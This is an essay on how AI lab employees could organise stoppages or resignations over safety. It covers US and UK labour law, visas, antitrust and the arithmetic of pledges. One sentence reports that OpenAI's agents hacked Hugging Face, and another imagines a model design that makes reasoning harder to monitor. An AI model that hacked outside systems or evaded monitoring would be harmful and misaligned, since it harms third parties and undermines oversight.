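Under a proposal on an AI safety forum, if a lab broke its safety commitments and staff resigned, a non-profit would hire those who needed a job to stay in the country. Grant makers would pay for the lawyers and visa applications. The person who proposed this noted that non-profits are exempt from the annual limit on new H-1B visas.

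The exemption from the H-1B limit covers universities, non-profits affiliated with them, and non-profit or government research organizations, but not every charity. It matters less than it seems, because most H-1B holders at a company have already been counted against the limit and can normally change employers without being counted again. The harder problem is finding a genuine job within 60 days.

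An employer can't sponsor someone just to keep her in the country. The job must need specialist knowledge, she must actually do it, and the employer must pay at least the going rate for that work in that area, so a $550 weekly payment wouldn't be enough. If 50 of the 200 people in the example needed such jobs at $200,000 a year, their salaries alone would cost $10 million a year. The proposal's author also worried that the government might object to an organization set up in advance to hire whoever quit.

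An established research group with unfilled positions and real projects would be in a stronger position. It could prepare job descriptions and much of the paperwork before anyone resigned, and an H-1B holder can usually start a new job as soon as the new employer has filed its petition. But few AI safety groups could take on 50 researchers in two months.

The plan also fits resignations much better than temporary stoppages. A visa holder who moves to a non-profit and wants to return to the lab eight weeks later needs the lab to sponsor her again, so for a short stoppage she is better off remaining the lab's employee for as long as she can. Signers without visa problems could take riskier roles, such as openly refusing work, while visa holders used approved leave.

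A conditional pledge makes the non-profit's planning harder, because it will have to create either no new jobs or dozens at once. Donors could partly solve this by promising in advance to fund a fixed number of research jobs if the pledge takes effect. Visa holders would need to see that promise in writing before signing, since they would have only 60 days to find another job if the money didn't come.

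## What the law protects when there is no union

A strike fund for AI lab staff could cover their living costs, but not the equity they would lose if the company fired them. A company has more reason not to fire strikers if doing so is illegal. In the United States, whether it is illegal depends mainly on what the strike is about. In Britain, it also depends on whether a union called the strike.

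### Acting together about work

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives American employees the right to act together for their "mutual aid or protection". Lawyers call this concerted activity, and an employer that punishes it breaks the law even if nobody at the workplace belongs to a union. The National Labor Relations Board's official guide, *Concerted activity*, says employees have this right even with "zero interest in having a union".

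The leading case is NLRB v. Washington Aluminum Co. (1962). Seven machine-shop workers went home on a very cold morning in January 1959 because the furnace had broken down, and the company fired them under a rule against leaving without the foreman's permission. The Supreme Court held that the firings were illegal, even though the workers hadn't presented a demand before they left, the company was already repairing the furnace, and walking out may have been unwise. Open Casebook's *Rights to refuse dangerous work and the NLRA*, a teaching text, uses the case to show that the right covers refusing to work as well as complaining.

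Workers also keep this right when they talk to the press. The NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity* describes poultry workers who walked out when their employer began charging them 50 cents a pair for the gloves they wore on the line. Two women told a local newspaper about it and were soon fired. The Board found the firings illegal.

Berger explains in *Miller Plastic Explores Concertedness* that the law protects employees' action only if it is concerted and for mutual aid or protection. Two colleagues who agree to complain together easily meet the first requirement, and even one person can if she is trying to get colleagues to act. Since 2023 the National Labor Relations Board has considered all the circumstances when judging whether action is concerted, according to its *Board Returns to Totality of Circumstances Test for Determining Concerted Activity*. People worried about AI will find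 the purpose requirement much harder to meet.

A group that satisfies both still has far fewer rights than a recognized union:

| Question | Informal group of employees | Recognized union |
|---|---|---|
| May the company fire people for complaining or striking together about working conditions? | No | No |
| Must it negotiate? | No | Yes, over pay, hours and conditions |
| May it change those terms without negotiating? | Yes | Generally not |
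| Does it need a good reason to fire someone? | No, though some reasons are illegal | Usually, if the union wins a contract that says so |
| May an employee bring a representative to an interview that could lead to discipline? | Not under current Board law | Yes |

Enforcement is slow and the penalties are mild. An employee has six months to file a charge with the Board. She must submit her initial evidence within two weeks of filing, and the case then waits until an agent has time for it, according to Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules against NLRB's Cemex Decision* (2026). If she wins, the Board can order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages, minus what she earned elsewhere in the meantime. A researcher whom a rival hires within a month may be owed very little in salary, so the threat of a Board order does little to stop a rich company from firing her.

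### Research leads and senior scientists

Supervisors don't have Section 7 rights, so a company may generally fire a supervisor for joining her team's walkout, as the Board confirmed in Parker-Robb Chevrolet (1982).

The powers that make someone a supervisor, such as hiring or responsibly directing colleagues, also keep her out of a bargaining unit. Under NLRB v. Kentucky River Community Care (2001), the party claiming that she has such a power must prove it. The Board held in Oakwood Healthcare (2006) that someone "responsibly directs" colleagues only if she can correct their work and may suffer consequences herself when they do it badly. It also held that someone who supervises part of the time counts as a supervisor if she does so regularly and for a substantial share of her working time, which the Board has put as low as 10% to 15%.

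A research lead who divides up experiments among four colleagues probably isn't a supervisor if her own manager sets the priorities and holds each researcher individually responsible for poor work. She probably is one if her bonus depends on the team's results and she can reassign people who fall behind.

The hiring power may make more people supervisors, since AI researchers spend a lot of time interviewing candidates. One supervisory power is enough, and the power to recommend hiring counts if managers normally follow the recommendation without looking into it themselves. In July 2026 the Board agreed that a technical director at CounterPulse, a San Francisco arts organization, had this power, according to NLRB (2026). An interviewer does not have it if their comments go to a committee that makes its own decision.

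Senior scientists face a separate exclusion for managerial employees, who form and carry out the employer's policies. In 1980 the Supreme Court applied it to professors at Yeshiva University because they largely controlled what the university taught and whom it admitted. A lab could argue the same about a scientist who decides which models the company trains next.

### Replacing strikers

The right to strike over working conditions doesn't guarantee that strikers will get their jobs back. In 1935, telegraph operators struck at the San Francisco office of Mackay Radio, which brought in staff from other cities. Some of the replacements wanted to stay. The Supreme Court ruled in 1938 that the company could keep them and didn't have to make room for the strikers, but that it had broken the law by singling out union activists to be left without jobs.

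A striker whose employer has permanently replaced her remains an employee and has a claim to the next comparable vacancy, unless she has found an equivalent job elsewhere. But an employer can't permanently replace workers who strike over its own violations of labor law, which is why the security guards at California's technology companies called their walkout an unfair-labor-practice strike. If a lab illegally fired an organizer and her colleagues walked out over it, the lab would have to give them their jobs back.

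Employees can also lose protection by striking in short bursts. In 2019 the Board held that Walmart could discipline employees who had joined the fourth in a series of brief strikes, because the strikes were part of one plan to walk out, come back and walk out again for the same goal. Two stoppages are usually safe, but a pledge to stop work every Friday would put signers' protection at risk. Even a one-hour trial stoppage before a longer one carries some risk if the organizers' messages describe it as the start of a series.

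Someone who goes to work but refuses some of her duties is in an even weaker position, because the Board doesn't let employees draw pay while choosing which parts of the job to do. The law therefore wouldn't protect staff who came to work and did only safety projects, which was one option in the proposal for a pledge across the labs. There are exceptions for dangerous work. At the St. Paul Park refinery, two workers objected to a new way of cleaning lines, and managers sent one of them home when he refused to do it. JD Supra's *Refusal to Work Can Be Protected* reports that the federal appeals court for the upper Midwest sided with him. He refused one task that might have hurt him and his co-worker, whereas AI lab staff would mostly be refusing work they think might hurt everyone else.

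### When the danger is to the public

Eastex v. NLRB (1978) is the main authority on how far "mutual aid or protection" extends. A union at a Texas paper mill wanted to give out a newsletter that criticized the president's veto of a higher minimum wage and urged employees to oppose anti-union wording in the state constitution. The mill's owner refused, saying it had no control over either issue. The Supreme Court sided with the union because employees can seek to "improve their lot as employees" through politics as well as through their own employer. It added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests to qualify, and left the Board to decide which ones.

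The closest cases to AI safety come from nursing homes and hospitals. In a 2004 decision involving The Waters of Orchard Park, a New York nursing home, the Board held that the Act didn't cover nurses' call to a state hotline about excessive heat in the building. The heat presumably affected the staff too, but their complaint was about the patients. By contrast, the Board has protected nurses who say publicly that short staffing endangers patients, because staffing determines their own workload.

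In Five Star Transportation (2007), school bus drivers wrote to a school committee to oppose a contractor that was about to take over their routes. The National Labor Relations Board protected drivers who had written about their pay and jobs, but not those who had written only about children's safety or had simply attacked the company's record. Although all of their jobs depended on the same contract, the company could refuse to hire the second group because of their letters.

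By this standard, saying "this model could kill people" is like the hotline call, while saying "six of us have a week to check a model that needs thirty people and two months" is like the nurses' complaint about staffing.

The present Board is applying the requirement strictly. In 2024 it had protected a Home Depot employee who refused to remove "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, from a work apron, according to NLRB's *Board Rules Employee's "Black Lives Matter" Action at Home Depot Was Protected*. The refusal had grown out of earlier complaints about racial discrimination in that store. An appeals court threw out the decision in 2025 without settling whether the Act covered the display. On 31 July 2026 the Board found that a display of the same slogan by Whole Foods employees had no goal related to their working conditions. Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Holds Whole Foods Lawfully Prohibited Employees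 from Wearing 'Black Lives Matter'* (2026) explains that the Board accepted that the employees had acted together, so they lost only because of the display's purpose.

A dispute at Microsoft is even closer to the ones at AI labs. In May 2024 employees launched a petition demanding that the company end cloud computing contracts with Israel, and two of them later organized an event at its headquarters. Redmond, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, an employers' lobby, recounts that Microsoft repeatedly told them to hold it off company property and fired them when they went ahead. In July 2026 lawyers in the Board's Division of Advice, which tells regional offices how to handle difficult cases, concluded that the firings were lawful because the protest's main aims were to end the contracts and draw attention to Gaza. The lawyers rejected an argument that damage to Microsoft's reputation could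 affect employees' pay. According to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026), this reasoning means that a protest is protected only if it is about a workplace concern itself.

Decker (2026) points out in *September 4, 2026* that the memo doesn't bind anyone, and a lawyer quoted in McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* thinks a Board under another president could decide differently. That is even more likely now that the Supreme Court has let presidents remove the heads of such agencies at will, a change that Ogletree's *Practical NLRB Advisor Issue 31* discusses. But a new administration probably won't help organizers much on this point, because the Whole Foods ruling on the slogan was unanimous. David Prouty, a Democrat who dissented on another part of the case, joined it.

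Complaints to outsiders are riskier. In April 2026 the NLRB upheld the firing of a Korean Resource Center employee who had emailed an outside partner about a mural they were designing together. It accepted that the email grew out of earlier joint complaints but found that its purpose wasn't mutual aid. An AI researcher who emails an outside evaluator about a model's behavior could be unprotected for the same reason.

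Whistleblower law may protect her better. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars the largest AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to a responsible person inside the company. It protects an employee who makes such a report alone, but it doesn't give anyone a right to stop work.

### Scott Alexander's argument

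Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2026 that AI staff could get most of what they need without their employer recognizing a union. Two employees can put up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union", and the law will forbid the company from firing them for belonging to it, planning with colleagues or striking over conditions. Many safety demands are also workplace demands, such as protection for whistleblowers and enough people on the safety team. The best example is a demand to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of making better AI. That would automate researchers' own jobs, so the demand might attract colleagues who don't worry about AI destroying the world.

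If a demand has nothing to do with work, he continues, staff can still strike over it, and they lose only the legal protection against being fired. Losing it would matter little, because good researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each, a lab couldn't easily replace dozens of them, and firing them would be a public-relations disaster.

Two employees who strike together satisfy the legal requirement that their activity be concerted, even without a union. But if they strike to stop a dangerous model, they have no more protection than one employee would, unless the strike is also about their working conditions.

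Alexander's examples of overlap vary in strength. Whistleblower protection concerns how the company treats its own staff, and the size of the safety team closely resembles nurse staffing, so both are good candidates. A demand for outside audits needs a further link to working conditions, perhaps that staff would otherwise have to approve models they had no time to examine. Job loss from automation is an ordinary labor grievance and probably the best of the four. Alexander rejects the shortcut of arguing that human extinction would worsen working conditions, because a danger that falls equally on everyone isn't specific to employees.

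If the strikers' main demand is about jobs, the company can settle by meeting it. Suppose 300 researchers strike against automated research, and the lab offers them five years' guaranteed employment and faster vesting. The lab has then met the demand that made the strike lawful, and it can go on automating. Researchers who struck because they feared the technology would have to hold out for something else, with less legal protection. Adding a token workplace demand to a safety pledge won't help much either if every speech and message from the organizers is about extinction, because the company's lawyers will use them as evidence of the strike's purpose.

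Scarcity is a real advantage, as the threat by more than 700 OpenAI employees in 2023 showed. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's managers worry so much about losing people that the company hasn't had layoffs in years. But scarcity protects people when they act in large numbers, and a campaign begins with a handful. Google fired about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel, and it didn't reverse the firings even though they made national news. Few of those employees were leading AI researchers, so this is only partial evidence against Alexander.

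In early October 2026, OpenAI also fired three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI said the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information. The researchers said this was a pretext, and Balesni wrote that the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Alexander thinks the accusations were probably false and that a union would have made OpenAI more careful.

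A recognized union with a contract might have helped the three, since it could have demanded evidence and taken the dispute to an arbitrator. An informal group would have had to show that OpenAI fired them for concerted activity about work, and talking to outside evaluators is weak support for that claim. Confidentiality rules weaken it further. Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins* describes another memo by the Board's lawyers, released in March 2026, which found that a company could fire an employee for posting a password-protected link to a confidential meeting. In September the Board also dropped tests that gave employees some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. A company can now more easily justify firing someone who loses her temper with a manager during a protest.

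The AI safety forum post proposing that non-profits hire people who resign was much more pessimistic about unions. Its author argued that unions can't negotiate over business strategy, that anyone who leads a team probably can't join, and that visas and unvested equity make a threat to quit hard to believe. He later added that Matt Bruenig, an American labor lawyer, largely disagreed and had persuaded him that a union was possible. A reader replied that leading a team doesn't make someone a supervisor, which is correct under the Oakwood test.

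The proposal is nearly right about recognized unions and business strategy. A company must bargain over what a business decision does to employees, such as layoffs, but often not over the decision itself. The company can agree to discuss a model's safety, but a recognized union may not strike or hold up a contract to force agreement on a subject outside pay, hours and working conditions. Borg-Warner, which stopped an employer from insisting on a strike-vote clause, limits unions in the same way. Alexander is therefore right that a union gives something up when it is recognized. An informal group can ask for anything, but the law doesn't protect it if the subject is too far from work.

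### Promises between staff at two labs

Alexander's most ambitious idea concerns rival companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers order a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because Anthropic might build it first. OpenAI's staff could ask whether Anthropic's staff would strike if Anthropic built it. If they would, neither company needs to fear being overtaken by the other.

This might legally make both groups labor organizations. The statute defines a labor organization as any organization in which employees participate and which exists, at least partly, to deal with employers about grievances, pay, hours or conditions. It doesn't need a members' list, dues or recognition. "Dealing with" covers less than formal bargaining, but usually means a pattern in which the group makes proposals and managers respond. The OpenAI Safety Union would qualify if it regularly took staffing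 demands to the company, but an office chat group that never approaches management wouldn't. So the workplace demands that protect a group from firings can also bring it under the rules on secondary boycotts.

Those rules prohibit a labor organization from striking, or threatening to strike, to make one business stop dealing with another. Alexander's example seems fairly safe under them, because two AI labs are competitors rather than customer and supplier, and Anthropic's staff would be striking against their own employer over its own model. A strike by a cloud company's staff to make it stop selling computing power to a lab would be far riskier legally.

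A boycott can be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1980 the dockworkers' union stopped handling Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan. An importer of Russian wood products sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the boycott was illegal, even though it was political and the union wanted nothing from the companies it hurt. A labor organization at Google that struck to end a Pentagon contract would have a stronger defense than the dockworkers had, because it would be disputing Google's own decision. But a court might still see the strike as pressure on Google to stop doing business with a customer.

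Alexander isn't worried about borderline cases, because litigation could outlast the time left before AI surpasses people and the penalties would probably be weak. He is right about the delay for most labor charges, but it helps companies at least as much as staff. In 2014, janitors in San Francisco picketed outside the building they cleaned, and their employers fired them. The Board at first found that the picketing was an illegal secondary boycott, but an appeals court disagreed. According to NLRB (2026), a court enforced an order in the janitors' favor on 21 August 2026, almost 12 years later. Charges over secondary boycotts move faster. If the Board's regional office finds reasonable cause to believe a charge, it must immediately ask a court for an injunction, and businesses that lose money can sue the labor organization for damages.

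**Antitrust law** is the other risk, since two companies that agreed not to build a product would be restraining competition. Congress exempted much union activity from these laws. In United States v. Hutcheson (1941), the Supreme Court said the exemption covers a union that acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with non-labor groups. Staff at two labs who agree between themselves when each group will strike have a reasonable claim to the exemption if the strikes concern their work. The claim is weaker if their only goal is public safety, because the exemption protects labor's interests. No court has ruled on a strike like this one.

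The exemption disappears if the companies take part. In Allen Bradley (1945), the Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had combined with manufacturers and contractors to keep out competitors' products. This creates a legal risk for Alexander's suggestion that staff who trust their company should organize to give it options that executives can't pursue themselves. If an executive privately encouraged staff at both companies to threaten strikes, a prosecutor could describe the arrangement as the companies' own agreement, made through their employees. Alexander concedes that a "nod-and-wink deal" between the two chief executives might be illegal. A pledge signed by vice presidents and founders would raise the same suspicion.

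### Trade disputes in Britain

British law has no general equivalent of Section 7. It protects people who belong to a union, take part in its activities or report wrongdoing, but striking is reasonably safe only if a union backs the strike.

The strike also has to concern a trade dispute, meaning one between workers and their own employer that relates wholly or mainly to matters on a statutory list. The list includes terms and conditions, dismissal, discipline, and the allocation of work or duties. In 1977, broadcasting staff threatened to stop the BBC transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa because of apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this wasn't a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested it could have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

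The project-refusal clause that DeepMind's organizers want is almost exactly what Lord Denning suggested, but his suggestion isn't secure. Another senior judge, Lord Cross, later said that a union can't turn an unconnected dispute into one about conditions by insisting that the employer write suitable terms into the contract. The DeepMind clause would decide what staff do each day, which should help. A 1993 case should also help. Teachers had boycotted school tests that many of them thought were bad for children, but the court accepted that the dispute was mainly about workload.

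Each group of staff also needs a dispute with its own employer. DeepMind researchers couldn't lawfully strike just to support colleagues at OpenAI, so a pledge across several companies would need a separate demand at each one.

Strikers break their employment contracts whether or not there has been a ballot, but the employer's options depend on whether a union called the strike and whether any strikers belong to one. If a union has called the strike lawfully, dismissing someone for joining it is automatically unfair. If union members strike without their union's authorization, the action is unofficial and, with few exceptions, the company can dismiss some of them and keep others. If none of the strikers belongs to any union, the action isn't unofficial, and the company can dismiss all of them. But those it dismisses can bring claims if it keeps some strikers or takes some back within three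 months. At DeepMind, where the CWU has members, stopping work under a private pledge would almost certainly be unofficial action unless a union adopted it.

British law on public danger is more generous than American law in one respect. An employee may take appropriate steps to protect herself or "other persons" from a danger that she reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In 1999 an appeal tribunal held, in the case of a chef who had refused to cook food he thought unfit to eat, that "other persons" could include the public. A researcher would struggle to show that a training run was an imminent danger, but her claim wouldn't fail merely because the people at risk were members of the public.

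DeepMind's contracts barred researchers for life from making negative statements about the company, as Sofia Liguori revealed when she resigned. Steinhorn reports that the company is looking to amend the clause retroactively. Such a clause can't stop disclosures that whistleblower law protects, but it might make staff hesitate to explain publicly why they had stopped work.

Management's reported position, that bargaining covers only holiday pay and hours, is close to the legal minimum. When the Central Arbitration Committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the right to bargain covers pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree on more. The law allows trade disputes over a longer list of subjects. Even if a union at DeepMind failed to get project refusals onto the bargaining agenda, it could therefore call a strike over them if it won a ballot.

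## Designing a pledge for the staff of one AI lab

Two people have drafted pledges that AI lab staff could sign without a union. The more detailed draft, in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, dates from May 2026. Each signer promises to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees at every leading lab sign the same statement. The labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. The author left N and K open and wanted to survey staff first on which version, if any, they would sign.

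Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked. A website would keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect, but it would publish a tally for each lab under a label such as "Org. A". The labels would hide little. For example, if Org. C's tally doubled in the week after an accident at OpenAI, anyone could guess which lab it was.

A pledge that needs N signers at each of seven labs would be very hard to trigger. If each lab independently had a 90% chance of reaching N, all seven would reach it only about 48% of the time. At 70% each, the figure is about 8%. Success at one lab would probably help the others, but the author warns that staff in China may face government scrutiny on top of the usual risks. The pledge would include every lab because rivals could otherwise catch up. A commenter estimated in May that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were two to five months behind the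 leader, so they could overtake it during a year-long stoppage but would struggle to during a four-week one.

The idea comes from a moratorium on mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Synthetic biologists agreed to stop working toward it because it could be catastrophic. Most of them worked at universities and could choose other projects, whereas AI lab staff would be refusing the work their employer pays them to do.

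The other draft, posted on an AI safety forum, is a standard agreement to resign. Everyone signs the same text, which names limits the company must not cross, and resigns if it crosses one. A third party keeps the names confidential, tells the company how many people have signed, and might also rule on whether the company has crossed a limit. The drafter thought the limits would be the hardest part to write, because managers would look for ways around the wording, and because the company might not cross a limit serious enough to make mass resignation believable until it was too late for resigning to help. A commenter added that people who resign give up their bargaining power.

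The resignation agreement does have one advantage over the May pledge. Managers can prevent the resignations by staying within the limits, whereas the May pledge depends only on the number of signers, so nothing the company does can satisfy the signers.

Civic Tech Field Guide's *The General Strike US* (2025) describes a campaign, founded in 2022, that asks Americans to sign a Strike Card. Signers commit to act together once there are 11 million of them, or 3.5% of the population. The campaign was still collecting signatures in February 2026, according to The Perspective's *General strikes in the US* (2026). A separate petition, MoveOn's *American National General Strike*, has a threshold of two million.

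The 3.5% figure matches a rule of thumb from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who counted people who took part in protests rather than those who had promised to. If one signer in three went on strike, the campaign would need 33 million cards to get 11 million strikers.

### A card, then a vote

Suppose organizers at an American lab think that a four-week stoppage by 200 people would delay the lab's next model enough to matter. The 800 eligible staff are researchers and engineers who train or improve models. Safety and security staff are excluded, because if they stopped work, the lab would build models just as fast with less protection.

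The drafts above use one signature both to express support and to commit the signer to act. Unions separate these steps, and the organizers should too. The organizers would start with a card stating that the signer supports a particular demand and wants a vote on stopping work over it. The card commits her to nothing. The later ballot asks whether she will stop all work for four weeks from a stated date if at least 400 of the 800 say yes.

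| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Eligible staff | 800 named people, employed on a fixed date |
| Expiry | Cards lapse after six months, and yes votes lapse if work hasn't stopped within 30 days |
| Withdrawal | A signer can withdraw at any time until the ballot closes, and leaving the lab cancels her card |
| Names | A law firm checks them and reports only whether the count reached its threshold |
| Start | 14 days after the result, unless a committee of seven signers cancels by majority vote |
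| End | After four weeks, or earlier if the company meets the demand or the committee calls everyone back |
| Fund | $4.9 million in the bank, and written promises of another $4.9 million |

Organizers could name the teams and projects whose work would stop. Irving (2026) similarly argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company pausing on its own can define the pause using its existing teams, which is much easier than writing a definition that fits the whole industry. Signers would stop work completely, because American law gives partial strikes little protection.

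Nobody should sign on a work computer. Bansal (2026) reports in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* that Meta began recording employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI models. Astral Codex Ten warns that companies investigating a leak check how often each employee opened the leaked document, so a shared file of the pledge's text would also be risky.

The automatic start date is a compromise between having a leader and having none. Steinhorn reports that the union organizers at DeepMind took some inspiration from a leaderless Serbian student movement. Without a leader, there is nobody for the company to fire or win over, but somebody still has to choose the day the strike starts. If the pledge sets the day in advance, nobody has to call the strike, and the committee can only call it off. The signers can't hold a strike threat over negotiations for months,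 as union leaders can. They have two weeks, during which the company can make an offer but can also prepare.

The pledge should demand something an outsider can check. Astral Codex Ten suggests holding companies to commitments they made in September 2026, for example by demanding that they give independent evaluators the same access as employees by a certain date. Staff could also demand that the lab publish how much of its computing power goes to safety work. Anthropic has already published a figure, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Either demand would need a link to employees' own working conditions to qualify for legal protection.

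The signers should go back to work early only when the evaluators can log in, not when management makes a new promise. Lovely recounts that Google agreed to an independent ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, and that the board met in 2015 and never again.

Irving describes another kind of ending, in which a company resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. He warns that companies find such conditions hard to act on because the evidence about rivals is ambiguous. Staff at two labs could agree on a similar condition, with the first group returning to work after two weeks if the second hasn't voted to join. They would have less trouble acting on it because it depends on a counted vote.

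Under the assumptions used for the eight-week stoppage, a fund for 200 people over four weeks needs $2 million for living costs, $0.5 million for health insurance and $2.4 million for legal help. If all 400 yes voters keep their word, the total doubles, so the organizers need enough money promised to cover a higher turnout than they expect. State benefits won't help much, because only New Jersey, New York, Oregon and Washington pay unemployment insurance to strikers, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025*.

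Some of the money could come from people who have worked at the labs. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that Jacob Coxon has pledged to donate his equity, and also covers Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. Once employees can sell their shares, a few of them could pay for the whole fund.

### How many signatures

The number of cards needed is the target number of participants divided by the product of two retention rates:

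signatures = participants ÷ (share of card signers who vote yes × share of yes voters who stop work)

With rates of 0.8 and 0.5, two in five people who sign a card would stop work, so 200 participants require 500 signed cards, or 62.5% of the lab.

Both rates vary widely in the labor record. Unions got yes votes from 72% of card signers in the 31 elections of the 1970s, roughly 50% at Innercare and roughly 95% at the Seattle Art Museum. At Samsung, the number of people who struck was about 32% of the number who had voted to, while about 89% of the football players who had voted yes were still on strike on the last full day. The table shows how many cards are needed to get 200 participants, with a 50% strike rate included for comparison.

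| Card signers who vote yes | If 32% of yes voters stop work | If 50% do | If 89% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,250 | 800 | 450 |
| 72% | 869 | 556 | 313 |
| 95% | 658 | 422 | 237 |

In three of the nine cases, the organizers would need a card from everyone at the lab or from more people than work there. The football players' rate is probably too optimistic for a lab with no union.

The formula leaves out people who vote yes without signing a card. In the 1970s elections, 21% of non-signers did so. If the same share did so here, and if half of yes voters stopped work, the organizers would need 455 cards instead of 556. But voting for a union didn't require those non-signers to give up any pay, so the organizers would be unwise to count on the same share here.

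With exactly 500 cards, the organizers would also have only about an even chance of getting 200 participants. If people decide independently, about 535 cards would raise the chance to 90%. But if a threatening letter to all staff cut the strike rate from 50% to 40%, the organizers would need 625 cards just to have an even chance.

The ballot, rather than the card count, should therefore trigger the stoppage. After the vote, the organizers know how many signers have dropped out and only have to guess how many yes voters won't strike. If half of the yes voters strike, the organizers need 400 yes votes to get 200 participants, so the pledge sets its threshold at 400. They use the card count only to decide when a ballot is worth holding.

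Lab staff have signed in such numbers before. More than 90% of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign in 2023, but they wanted their chief executive back, and Microsoft had promised them jobs. The July 2026 letter asking the US government for help in developing ways to slow AI development had 1,224 signers, a much smaller share of staff. Andrew Trask compared the names with each company's staff on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so signing was about as safe as signing such a letter can be.

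Those percentages include salespeople and other staff who don't build models. Suppose a third of Anthropic's employees build models, and all 546 of its signers were among them. The share would rise to 29%, or about 235 people in a unit of 800. At the rates of 0.8 and 0.5, 94 of them would take part, fewer than half the target. Support could go higher, because the letter wasn't a card campaign in which organizers approach every colleague. But organizers would have to more than double that support while asking much more of each signer.

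### Headcount or key teams

The effect of a stoppage by 200 people depends on who they are. Suppose that 40 of the 800 work on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, and 30 keep the computing clusters running. If the 200 were spread evenly across the staff, about ten would come from pretraining and seven or eight from the clusters team, and their colleagues could probably cover for them. If 35 of the 70 people on those two teams stopped work, the next model might be late even if everyone else kept working.

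The organizers could therefore require 400 yes votes overall and yes votes from 60% of each key team, or 24 of the 40 and 18 of the 30. This would prevent a stoppage that nobody notices, but it would also let 13 people on the clusters team block a stoppage that the other 787 wanted.

The company could take advantage of this if it learned of the condition. Paying 13 people a million dollars each would cost $13 million, much less than a delayed model would. Lovely describes a similar case from 2017, when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google. Google raised pay and stock awards for the founders and their staff, and they stayed. A raise given openly to defeat the pledge might break labor law, as Brown-Forman's raise did, but an AI lab can usually pay a star researcher more without having to justify it.

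Small teams also have less room for yes voters who don't act. If the plan depends on 15 of the 30 cluster engineers being absent and only half of yes voters act, all 30 have to vote yes. If they followed through at the football players' rate, 17 yes votes would be enough. Close colleagues tend to act together, as the football teams did both in keeping to the strike and in breaking it, so one conversation could decide what the whole group does.

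Senior people may be more sympathetic than the average employee. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed the July letter, and Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4% of the best-known names signed it. But signing a letter that the company endorses is weak evidence that they would stop work, and American law wouldn't protect many of them if they did, because they are supervisors.

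The organizers would do best to put only the headcount in the pledge and check support on the key teams privately. The law firm could tell the committee whether enough people on each team had signed, without giving numbers, and the committee could cancel the pledge if any team fell short. This undisclosed condition wouldn't mislead signers, because it could only release them from the pledge.

### Copying unions without having one

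The rules above copy union procedures, but the staff would have no union to carry them out, and the company would have no duty to negotiate with them. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that the labs respond to staff anyway, because they fear that employees will decide the company is in the wrong and that hiring and keeping talent will become harder. Steinhorn adds that the technology changes so fast that a replacement might spend all of training learning about a model the lab is about to retire. In 2023, OpenAI's board gave way to its employees within days, though it had no legal duty to listen to them.

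Lovely is more skeptical. He thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over military contracts, but he doesn't expect them to stop their employers from trying to automate all human work. Google's record fits this distinction. After widespread staff opposition, it didn't renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, in 2019. It gave up one customer but no part of its main business, and Palantir took over the contract. A demand for outside evaluators is closer in size to that concession than a demand to stop building better models, so it is more likely to succeed.

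A harder problem is that the signers have no standing organization. A union has lawyers, a bank account, paid staff and members who remember the last strike, while a group of signers might have only an encrypted chat and a law firm's phone number. This matters most after work stops, because if the company sends out letters on the second day, somebody has to call 200 people that evening.

Staff at the labs have begun to build a more permanent organization, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which grew out of a small side project to create stronger safeguards (Irish Times, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Astral Codex Ten says it is already supporting employees who want to organize. Staff could also work through an existing union. Bansal reports that Meta employees in London approached several unions and teamed up with United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the CWU. One employee told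 colleagues that they needed only 500 sign-ups to win recognition. An established union could hold the fund and hire the lawyers, but it would also bring restrictions on what the strike could be about.

### People who quit and people who collude

The people most willing to sign are also the most likely to leave. Mowshowitz argued in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (November 2026) that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", a strategy that Alexander had criticized. A commenter in *Do you work at an AI lab?* argued instead that concerned staff should stay until many of them can press for a pause together.

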